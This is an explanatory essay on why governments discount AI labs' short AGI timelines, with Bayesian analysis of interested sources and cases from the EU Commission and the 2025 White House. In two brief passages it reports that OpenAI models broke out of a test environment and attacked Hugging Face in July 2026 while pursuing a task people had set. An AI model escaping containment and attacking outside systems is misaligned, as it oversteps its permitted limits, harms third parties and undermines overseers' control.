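# Why governments discount frontier AI labs' short-timeline claims

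## What the labs claim and what it means to discount it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since the start of 2025, their leaders have said in interviews and in papers addressed to governments that AI will match or surpass people at most intellectual work within about five years, and some have said two. Such forecasts are called short-timeline claims. To discount a claim is to give it less weight than its speaker does, either in belief or in action. Most governments have discounted these claims by continuing to write budgets, laws and defence plans as if the claims were false or made no difference.

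Two terms recur in the labs' claims. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though each lab sets the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

### What the lab leaders have said

Anthropic made the most precise claim, and made it directly to the US government. On 6 March 2025, it responded to a White House Office of Science and Technology Policy request for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. The response (Anthropic, 2025) used the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI and defined it by four properties. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It could also use every interface open to a person doing digital work, reason through a task on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots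 and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic gave three different forecasts in its submission and on its website. It wrote in the body of the submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and in the introduction that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which runs to January 2029. Its website summary of the submission was firmer: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". An official who put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 at 15% could accept the first wording but would strongly disagree with the last. Anyone scoring Anthropic's forecast therefore has to choose which wording to score. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already spoken at Davos in January 2025 of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means by early 2027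 or early 2028.

OpenAI's leaders have made more claims and changed their terms more often. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI". TIME gave OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than humans at "most economically valuable work". In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. Altman conceded that he was seeing only a "larval version" of AI improving itself. He gave dates for some of his expectations, with agents doing real cognitive work in 2025, systems finding novel insights probably in 2026, and robots working in the physical world perhaps in 2027.

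By August he was calling AGI an unhelpful term (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). In September he told the newspaper Die Welt that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own", and that he would start to call that superintelligence (Fortune, 2025).

Outsiders can most easily hold OpenAI to the goals Altman set in a livestream on 28 October 2025: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements and was making strong progress towards the second. It used "intern" to mean a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some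 of which would take a skilled person several days.

Three days earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had gone further. At the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also hedged, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

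Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has been the most cautious of the three leaders, and his forecasts have moved the furthest. In June 2025 he thought AGI possible in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035 (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 he said at Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", the singularity being the point at which machine intelligence overtakes people. He told Axios that he still expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He stepped down as chief executive in August (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). By October his range was two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), an account of a Wall Street Journal profile. Over sixteen months,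 the near end of his range moved less than two years earlier and the far end almost six years earlier.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, gave the earliest date. "I think we'll hit AGI in 2026," he said in a December 2025 interview quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*.

These dates refer to different events. Brockman believed in September 2026 that AGI had arrived; the next month, Hassabis put it two to three years away. The gap probably comes more from their definitions than from disagreement about what current models can do. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed a severe test: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. OpenAI's traditional definition concerns economic value and does not require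 a discovery of that kind. A minister who hears "AGI by 2028" needs to ask what the speaker would count as AGI before treating the claim as a forecast.

### Three ways to discount a claim

A government can discount a short timeline by doubting the date. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, took this position in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had argued that AGI could arrive by 2027. Kannegieter argued that the forecast rested on several unproven assumptions: that models can reason, that training data will not run out, and that researchers will stop models from inventing facts. Kannegieter thought these problems could be solved, but only with new tools and more time. The paper also cited a survey in which AI researchers did not expect a 50% chance of automating complex knowledge work, such as AI research, until 2060. The technical evidence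 has aged badly. It included GPT-4's failure at five-digit arithmetic, but two years later GPT-6 Astra helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. The form of the argument has lasted better because it does not deny that AGI would matter. Kannegieter held that even a ten-year delay would change the right policy, since governments could use the decade for safety research and for building trust between states.

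A government can also accept a lab's date for AGI but doubt that the consequences will amount to an emergency, and some of Altman's own statements support that doubt. According to Windows Central, he proposed on the Big Technology Podcast that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. In his June 2025 essay, he had written that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, although he expected them to be wildly different in others.

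The same doubt appeared in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said that month, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. Jackson accepted that the models had crossed a boundary, but said they were pursuing a task that people had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

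Finally, a government can believe the claim and not act on it. This kind of discounting is the hardest to see from outside, because inaction looks the same whether or not the government believes the claim. Believing it also doesn't settle which action is right. Hassabis, who estimates that AGI is two to three years away, argued in October 2026 against writing rules before people understand the technology better, and said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". According to another report that Kanchwala cites, he also warned that month of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards.

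A government can also act on a lab's recommendations without believing its timeline. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House for government teams to test models for national security risks, tighter export controls on chips, classified channels between labs and intelligence agencies, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and AI tools in every federal office that processes text, images, audio or video. When the administration published its Action Plan that summer, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, and singled out infrastructure and federal adoption. But a government that expected AI to be merely a large and useful industry would also want power stations and better software. Those measures make sense on almost any timeline, so their adoption is little evidence that officials believed the predicted date. Adopting measures that make sense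 only if the date is roughly right would be stronger evidence.

### Weighing an interested source

An interested source is a speaker who gains from being believed, whether or not the claim is true. Lab leaders fit this definition. Altman gave his 2028 date on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital, as TechCrunch noted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. Brockman welcomed the AGI era at a product launch. By then, the declaration also had little consequence for OpenAI. The term had once triggered provisions of its contract with Microsoft, but Brockman told reporters that it no longer did. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Hassabis has a different interest. He told Axios that he chose "a little bit provocative" words partly to make governments and economists prepare with more urgency.

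People who think AGI is close are more likely to found a lab, join one and rise in it. A lab might therefore sincerely announce a short timeline even if AGI is far off.

Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much such a claim should move a listener. The rule needs three numbers. The prior is the probability that the listener gave the claim before the lab spoke. The other two are the probability that the lab would make the claim if it were true, and the probability that it would make the same claim if it were false. Then:

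P(true, given the claim) = P(claim if true) × prior ÷ [P(claim if true) × prior + P(claim if false) × (1 − prior)]

Suppose a listener initially thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and the lab would make the claim with probability 90% if it were true and 60% if it were false. In 100 such situations, the claim is true in 10, and the lab makes it in 9 of those. It is false in the other 90, and the lab still makes it in 54. The listener therefore hears the claim 63 times, and it is true in 9 of those, so hearing it raises the listener's belief from 10% to about 14%.

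The result depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. If the ratio were one, the listener would learn nothing about the claim from the evidence.

"They would say that anyway" is a reason to move the ratio towards one, where belief stays at the original 10%. It is not a reason to move the ratio below one, which would require labs to make the claim more often when it is false than when it is true. Someone who thinks a product is less likely to work after hearing a sales pitch has made a mistake, unless the pitch itself contained bad news.

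The lab's silence would have been stronger evidence than its claim. On the same numbers, a lab stays quiet 10% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false, so silence would cut belief in the claim from 10% to under 3%. A frontier lab that withdrew its forecast, or pushed it back by a decade, would therefore deserve more attention than one that repeated it.

Agreement between labs is weaker evidence than it seems. Three independent claims, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise belief in short timelines from 10% to 27%. But the labs raise money from similar investors, hire from the same pool and read each other's announcements, so the second and third claims add less than the first.

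The prior also matters more than the dispute over the labs' motives. If two governments distrust the labs equally but one starts at 10% and the other at 30%, they end at 14% and 39%.

A statement against interest, one that could harm its speaker, can have a much higher ratio. OpenAI may have made such statements in its September 2026 post, which admitted that the company does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors. The post also disclosed that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Admissions like these can lead to regulation and lawsuits. If a lab would make them with probability 30% when its short timeline is right and 5% when it is wrong, the ratio is 6, and a 10% prior becomes 40%. Those figures are only illustrative, and the second is open to dispute, because a company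 that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Some observers dismissed even the Hugging Face attack as a marketing stunt. If the second figure is 20% instead, the ratio falls to 1.5, no higher than for an ordinary announcement. Amodei's 2026 call for binding regulation of AI poses the same difficulty, since rules that burden a lab may burden its smaller rivals more.

### When doubt still calls for preparation

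A government that puts the probability of the claim at 14% thinks it is probably false, but should still prepare if the potential loss is large enough relative to the cost of preparing. Suppose preparing costs 1 unit and avoids a loss of 20 if the claim is true. Preparing is then worthwhile at any probability above 5%. At 14%, the expected saving is about 2.9. Even at the original 10%, before the lab made its claim, it was 2.

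As a general rule, a government should prepare when the probability that the labs' timeline is right exceeds a threshold, which is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would avoid. Doubt about the date lowers the probability. Doubt about the consequences reduces the expected loss, which raises the threshold. If preparing costs 1 and the loss is 5 instead of 20, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%, and a government that puts the probability at 14% can reasonably wait. A government that believes the claims but doesn't act is making an error only if its probability is above the threshold.

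The rule has limits, and sceptics can use it too. It assumes that preparation works and does little harm if the claim is false. If preparation averts only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 10%, which is still below 14%. But Kannegieter's strongest point was that some preparation does a lot of harm. A government convinced that a contest for superintelligence will end in three years might nationalise labs, shut out foreign researchers or ban certain large models. A measure that costs 5 is justified only if the probability is above 25%. The same 14% can therefore justify a team of government testers and better economic surveys, both of which Anthropic requested, but not an emergency takeover of the industry.

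The rule also doesn't oblige anyone to act on every alarming forecast. With these numbers, a single lab's claim moves a government past the 5% line only if the government's prior was already at least about 3.4%. A government that starts at 1% ends at 1.5% and doesn't need to act, provided it had good grounds for the 1%.

### A test for the reasons

A government's reason for doubting the labs should lower its belief in a claim only to the extent that the reason is more likely to arise if the claim is false than if it is true. This is the likelihood ratio again, applied to the listener's evidence. Suppose officials point to the absence of some sign of advanced AI. If that sign would be absent 90% of the time when the claim is false and 20% of the time when it is true, its absence should lower a 10% belief in the claim to about 2.4%. If it would be absent 80% of the time even when the claim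 is true, belief should fall only to about 9%. Officials might cite the absence with equal confidence in both cases, even though it is much weaker evidence in the second.

Some reasons come from habits or shortages rather than observations, and these determine what a government does before anyone weighs the evidence. For these reasons, too, we can ask whether the same office, with the same calendar and staff, would have reached a different conclusion if the claim had been true.

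Six reasons recur in the cases from Washington, Brussels, London and Beijing:

- Officials suspect that lab leaders talk up their technology in order to sell it and to raise money.
- Officials see no sign of the takeoff that some forecasts describe.
- Growth, employment and productivity figures do not show the change that the claims would lead an economist to expect.
- Budgets, laws and defence programmes run on calendars that have no place for a forecast of one or two years.
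- Governments employ few people who can examine a frontier model and judge the claim for themselves.
- Some politicians and officials distrust the people who issue the warnings, and reject the forecast along with them.

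## The European Commission's 2025 statement on human-level reasoning

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is an exception to the pattern of discounting short timelines, at least in what it said. In a speech at the Annual EU Budget Conference on 20 May 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

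Von der Leyen repeated the short timeline in a speech about the EU budget, which is set for seven years at a time. According to Strupczewski (2025), in *Next EU budget must be more flexible, have new revenues*, negotiators had already assigned 90% of the current €1.2 trillion budget in 2019 and 2020. Von der Leyen wanted more freedom in the budget for 2028 to 2034, and she cited AI, alongside floods and heatwaves, as something that planners could not foresee. Nothing she proposed in the speech depended on the short timeline, because flexible spending would be useful whether AI approached human reasoning in 2026 or in 2050, and the new budget would start more than a year after the date she gave.

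### Where the forecast came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed an access-to-documents request for the evidence behind the sentence. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited the scientific literature and its own services' professional knowledge, and named four people: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal.

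On 10 November 2025, the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. The letter had 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later it had more than 200. The signatories included cognitive scientists, computer scientists, ethicists, psychologists and sociologists, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. They also wanted the Commission to assess companies' claims about AI more rigorously in future and to obtain independent scientific advice.

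The signatories objected mainly to von der Leyen's sources. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the passage in which they called the executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They wrote that she had damaged the EU's credibility on scientific matters and encouraged a speculative bubble by repeating these forecasts without independent checks. They also worried that Commission staff would find it harder to judge the claims of companies they were supposed to regulate.

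That passage names Amodei, Huang and Altman but leaves out Bengio, the only one of the four who did not run a company selling AI or the chips it needs. If the Commission gave his view real weight, the signatories' objection applies to only part of its evidence.

It is also unclear whether the forecast came from the four names. The ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the Commission's answer had come from ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The Commission replied that its staff use AI under human oversight. If officials used a chatbot to prepare the answer, they may have been looking for support for a sentence already written. The older date has no clear source either. Von der Leyen did not cite a study, though the date resembles a result in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*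 (2016), a survey whose median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050.

The Commission did not retract the statement in its reply to the letter. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios. This is technically consistent with the speech, because AI can approach human reasoning without reaching it. But a forecast that AI will "approach" something is almost impossible to get wrong, and a listener in May would have heard a bolder claim than the one the Commission defended in November.

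In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Shrishak and Birhane, two of the Commission's critics, found similar language in its AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They argued that such speculation was costing taxpayers money, though some of their examples are stronger than others. The Commission's in-house text generator, at about €7 million over three years, could be worth buying even if AGI never arrives. The Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, before von der Leyen gave the speech. The EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity in five to seven years is a better example, because overbuilding would be expensive. In Ireland, data centres already used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024.

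### The argument from commercial interest

The signatories had good reasons to be suspicious. A frontier lab has to raise money for chips and data centres before it knows what the resulting model can do. An investor who expects AI to replace most intellectual work within five years will pay more for a share of the lab than one who expects a large software business, so the lab gains by persuading investors that AI will soon replace that work. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argued that investment in the labs depends heavily on this promise. In May 2026, Fortune put Anthropic's value at $900 billion. That figure doesn't separate what investors were paying for AGI from what they were paying for products that customers already buy, but even a small share for AGI would give the lab a strong reason to sound confident.

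Salvaggio argued that without an agreed threshold for AGI, a company can present almost any new model as a step towards it. Salvaggio contrasted Amodei's Nobel Prize standard with that of Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, whose test was whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million. A trading program might pass Suleyman's test but fail Amodei's.

Lab leaders also face few consequences for a missed date. A company can be prosecuted for misstating last year's revenue, but if it names the wrong year for AGI, it can usually just name another. Forecasters have no better record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) noted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, that nobody can score forecasts of AGI until it arrives. They cited an analysis of 95 older AI predictions, which found no difference between expert predictions,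 non-expert predictions and predictions that had already failed.

Some critics think even the labs' warnings are a form of promotion. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argued that executives talk about future catastrophe to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only the makers of these systems can control them. He pointed out that several executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. He also noted that in September 2023 von der Leyen repeated the wording of an open letter on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and then praised the industry's voluntary rules.

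The weak point in Kayser-Bril's argument is that warnings also invite regulation. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, considered the same suspicion in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The panel found it reasonable to doubt that companies gain from a story in which their technology ends humanity. Some lab leaders have also argued for rules that would cost them money.

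### What the argument leaves open

A lab's interest in being believed makes its claim weaker evidence, but not evidence of the opposite. The signatories could therefore ask von der Leyen to ignore what the three executives had said, but they needed evidence about AI itself to call her statement "inaccurate", as they also did. They argued that no empirical data supported a forecast of imminent human-level reasoning. They also faulted the executives for offering no "formal proof", but no forecast of a new technology could meet that standard, including the old date of 2050.

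Some people who take the possibility of superintelligence seriously have no stake in promoting it. In October 2025, Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton were among more than 850 public figures who called for a slowdown in the race to build it (Davies, 2025). Asking governments to hold back a frontier lab does not help it raise money. The call did not say when superintelligence might arrive, so it supports the view that superintelligence is a real prospect more than the view that it is close.

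Sarma and colleagues offer more direct evidence on dates. They found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier arrival, with central estimates from the markets and models falling in the 2030s. They also counted heavy investment as a signal, because investors stand to lose if they are wrong. This evidence isn't fully independent of the labs. The forecasters and the labs share social networks and incentives, as the study acknowledges, and can make the same mistakes. Optimistic forecasts also attract money and talent, which can bring the predicted date closer. A smaller concern is that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the study's text, although researchers directed, checked and revised it.

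Critics have interests too. The ICCL campaigns on privacy and discrimination, and a politician preoccupied with AGI has less time for either. Birhane leads a laboratory that audits existing AI systems. University researchers compete with the labs for students, computing power and public attention. According to the AAAI panel, academics also learned to avoid speculating about the future because their field went through several "winters", when funding and respect collapsed after researchers had promised too much. A scientist with that training may decline to endorse a short timeline whatever the evidence. Neither these interests and habits nor the labs' need for capital proves either side wrong.

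### What AI researchers expect

Critics of short timelines often cite a survey that accompanied the AAAI panel's report in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" was likely to produce AGI, 76% answered that it was unlikely or very unlikely. Salvaggio concluded that AGI was "hardly right around the corner".

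That conclusion goes further than the survey question, which did not mention a date, so researchers with different timelines could give the same answer. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 20% chance that scaling will ever be enough for AGI, and a 10% chance that it will be enough within five years. Both would answer "unlikely". Both also think there is an 80% chance that AGI needs a new method. If it does, the first gives researchers a 10% chance of finding and building that method within five years, and the second gives them 40%. The first therefore puts the total chance of AGI within five years at 18% (10% + 80% × 10%), and the second puts it at 42% (10% + 80% × 40%).

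The answers are still some evidence about dates, because needing a new method usually means waiting longer. Sarma and colleagues associate confidence in current methods with AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. They associate the view that targeted innovations are needed with AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s, and the view that deep learning will reach fundamental limits with AGI in the 2050s or later. The 76% could include people with either of the last two views.

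The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. Respondents might have counted new training methods, or links between language models and other software, as part of current approaches or as departures from them. TechSpot paraphrased the phrase as adding more computing power and data to current models, which is narrower than the original. Many respondents apparently thought current approaches lacked enough symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. About 62% of those who answered a question on reasoning said at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

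The 76% figure may also come from fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with bodies. The panel warned that the embodied AI group was self-selected. If the AGI questions worked the same way, people with strong views about AGI were probably more likely to answer them.

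Respondents to surveys that ask about dates predict later ones than the lab leaders do, but the gap is not large enough to rule out the leaders' dates. In the largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues polled thousands of researchers in 2023 who had recently published AI papers. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When the same question was asked a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060. A reader of the 2023 survey would have thought von der Leyen's date unlikely but not absurd.

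The survey's results are inconsistent in two ways. AI researchers evidently have no settled way of answering questions about timelines, which is a reason not to rely on any single date. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the other inconsistency. Respondents gave a 25% chance of AI doing every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of AI doing an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though that job is among the tasks the first system would have to do.

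A newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also expected slower progress than the lab leaders. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) compared its forecasts with the leaders' predictions of human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The organisers later corrected that wording. They had asked the experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for events. The average answer was 23%, which is not the probability that the scenario will happen. The experts also disagreed widely. Asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI, the most optimistic quarter said 50% and the least optimistic quarter said 10%.

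### If the claim had been true

Amodei, Altman and Huang would have had the same financial interest in May 2025 whether or not AI was about to approach human reasoning, because their companies would still have needed capital. Their definitions would also have been just as loose. Suspicion of their motives would therefore have led the signatories to the same conclusion even if the forecast had been right. The Commission's reasoning had the same fault, because an official who accepts what chief executives say will repeat a short timeline whether or not it is true.

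The request for independent advice was different, because outside scientists who examined the models could have reported different things in the two cases. The Commission was already seeking such advice through its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), which invited independent experts to advise the European AI Office, a body that helps enforce the EU's AI Act. In April 2026, the office held the first meeting of an Expert Forum on Frontier AI. According to the Commission, the experts expected frontier AI to drive one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history. They discussed where AI was heading, but mainly to advise on how Europe could build its own frontier models and keep access to other countries' models.

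## The White House case against fast takeoff in August 2025

On 9 August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a hostile label for people who warn of catastrophe from AI. OpenAI had released its GPT-5 model two days earlier, to widespread disappointment. The European Commission's critics had argued mostly from the labs' motives, but Sacks based his argument on the models, which he said did not show the signs a fast takeoff should have produced.

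### The signs Sacks looked for

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post in full, with an endorsement from the economist Tyler Cowen. According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar benchmark scores and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff. He counted five American companies in close competition, and thought models were specialising in areas such as coding or mathematics rather than one becoming all-knowing.

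Sacks's other two signs concerned the continued need for people. Models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", he wrote, so people had to supply context, prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat the process. He therefore called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". He didn't deny that AI was improving, and conceded that the race "could change".

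A forecast can be fairly tested by its predictions only once their dates have passed, and Sacks named no forecast and no date. The best-known detailed forecast at the time was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published in April 2025. It depicted AI agents substantially speeding up AI research by mid-2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. Vice President JD Vance had mentioned it publicly, according to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*.

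The scenario did not require one company to be far ahead by August 2025. Its fictional leading lab was only three to nine months ahead of its rivals late that year, and that lead became decisive only after AI had taken over much of the research. Close competition in 2025 therefore counted against a faster forecast, in which takeoff was already well under way, a claim Altman came close to making in his June essay. A close race also does not show who will lead later. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* pointed out that Google overtook search companies that had once looked established.

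The need for human prompting and checking was also consistent with short-timeline forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted that agents in mid-2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Anthropic did not expect systems that could work alone for days or weeks before late 2026. Altman's forecast that agents would do real cognitive work in 2025 had already come due, but agents can do such work even if a person has to check it.

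Sacks's point about objectives was also less reassuring than it sounded, because a model that cannot choose its final goal can still choose a harmful way of reaching it. OpenAI's models were pursuing a task that people had set when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Amodei had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, so in August even the early end of his range was nine months away. Jason Calacanis, who hosts a podcast with Sacks, predicted that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers before 2030, but later moved the date to 2035. There was some evidence that job losses had begun. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, cited a survey showing a 140% jump in layoffs in July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". That category is too broad to show how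 many jobs AI had replaced.

### GPT-5 as evidence of a slowdown

OpenAI handled the GPT-5 launch badly. The software that routed each question to a version of the model broke, users ran into tight limits, and many disliked the model's new personality. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things", according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*. The article predicted that policymakers would conclude that AI was slowing down, and cited Sacks's post as an early example.

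Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, went further than Sacks. He wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) that this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but wrong for the longer periods that matter to policy. He noted that GPT-5's reception was the only reason the White House had offered.

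GPT-5's name had raised expectations because OpenAI's earlier whole-number releases were much larger than their predecessors. Transformer pointed out that GPT-5 was not. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in the company's March 2025 submission to the White House that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal improvement therefore needs the same multiple of resources, so if one step takes 10 times the resources, two steps take 100 times. A model built with about the same resources as the last one should be only slightly better, unless its makers have found better methods. GPT-5 was therefore a poor test of whether larger models would continue to improve.

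Frequent releases also made progress look slower. OpenAI released one intermediate model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Mowshowitz argued that both jumps were large, but that users had seen the second in stages. OpenAI also had a stronger, unreleased model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The best available measure showed no slowdown. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time. The publication Transformer reported that GPT-5 fitted METR's existing exponential trend.

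But staying on trend did not confirm the labs' dates. METR had found that the length of tasks AI models could complete doubled about every seven months. GPT-5 could manage tasks of a little over two hours, and at that rate the figure would reach about 22 hours, or nearly three working days, by August 2027. That would be very useful but is not obviously Nobel Prize-level work. Anthropic's Jack Clark said at the end of August that powerful AI was still on track to be buildable by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz thought AGI within years was a real possibility, but he did not agree that powerful AI was on track for that date.

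Sacks could have made a stronger case by citing a forecast whose deadline was arriving. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, Mowshowitz put the figure at about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of production code. He thought Amodei had misjudged how quickly people would adopt the tools more than what the tools could do, but he still gave Anthropic's projections less weight because of the miss. One of his readers objected that Amodei might have meant only code at Anthropic. Even so, the miss was better evidence against a lab's timeline than an unpopular product launch.

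### The AI Action Plan's silence on dates

The administration's policy predates GPT-5, so the model's reception cannot explain it. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* pointed out in August 2025 that officials had already been treating the AI race as a contest for market share, above all for American chips. The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, two weeks before GPT-5. Sacks and Krishnan had spent six months producing it, according to Goldman (2025) in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*.

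The labs had not given the White House one agreed timeline. In its submission, Anthropic forecast powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It also expected "dramatic capability advancements" within two to four years, particularly in areas relevant to biological weapons and cybersecurity, and projected that training a single frontier model would require about five gigawatts of power by 2027. OpenAI's submission was vaguer. Lehane's covering letter described an American industry that "approaches" AGI but gave no date for reaching it. The letter mentioned 2030 only as the year by which China's Communist Party hoped to overtake the United States. In May, Altman (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" in *Winning the AI Race*, his testimony to a Senate committee.

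The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) does not mention AGI or superintelligence and gives no date for any AI capability. Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) reported the omission within about a week. The plan comes closest to a forecast when it warns that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks "in the near future", for example through cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons.

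The plan predicts that AI will eventually bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". But it identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations and in sectors such as health care, as the main obstacle to realising AI's potential. It also promises that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". This promise is hard to reconcile with the powerful AI that Anthropic had described to the White House.

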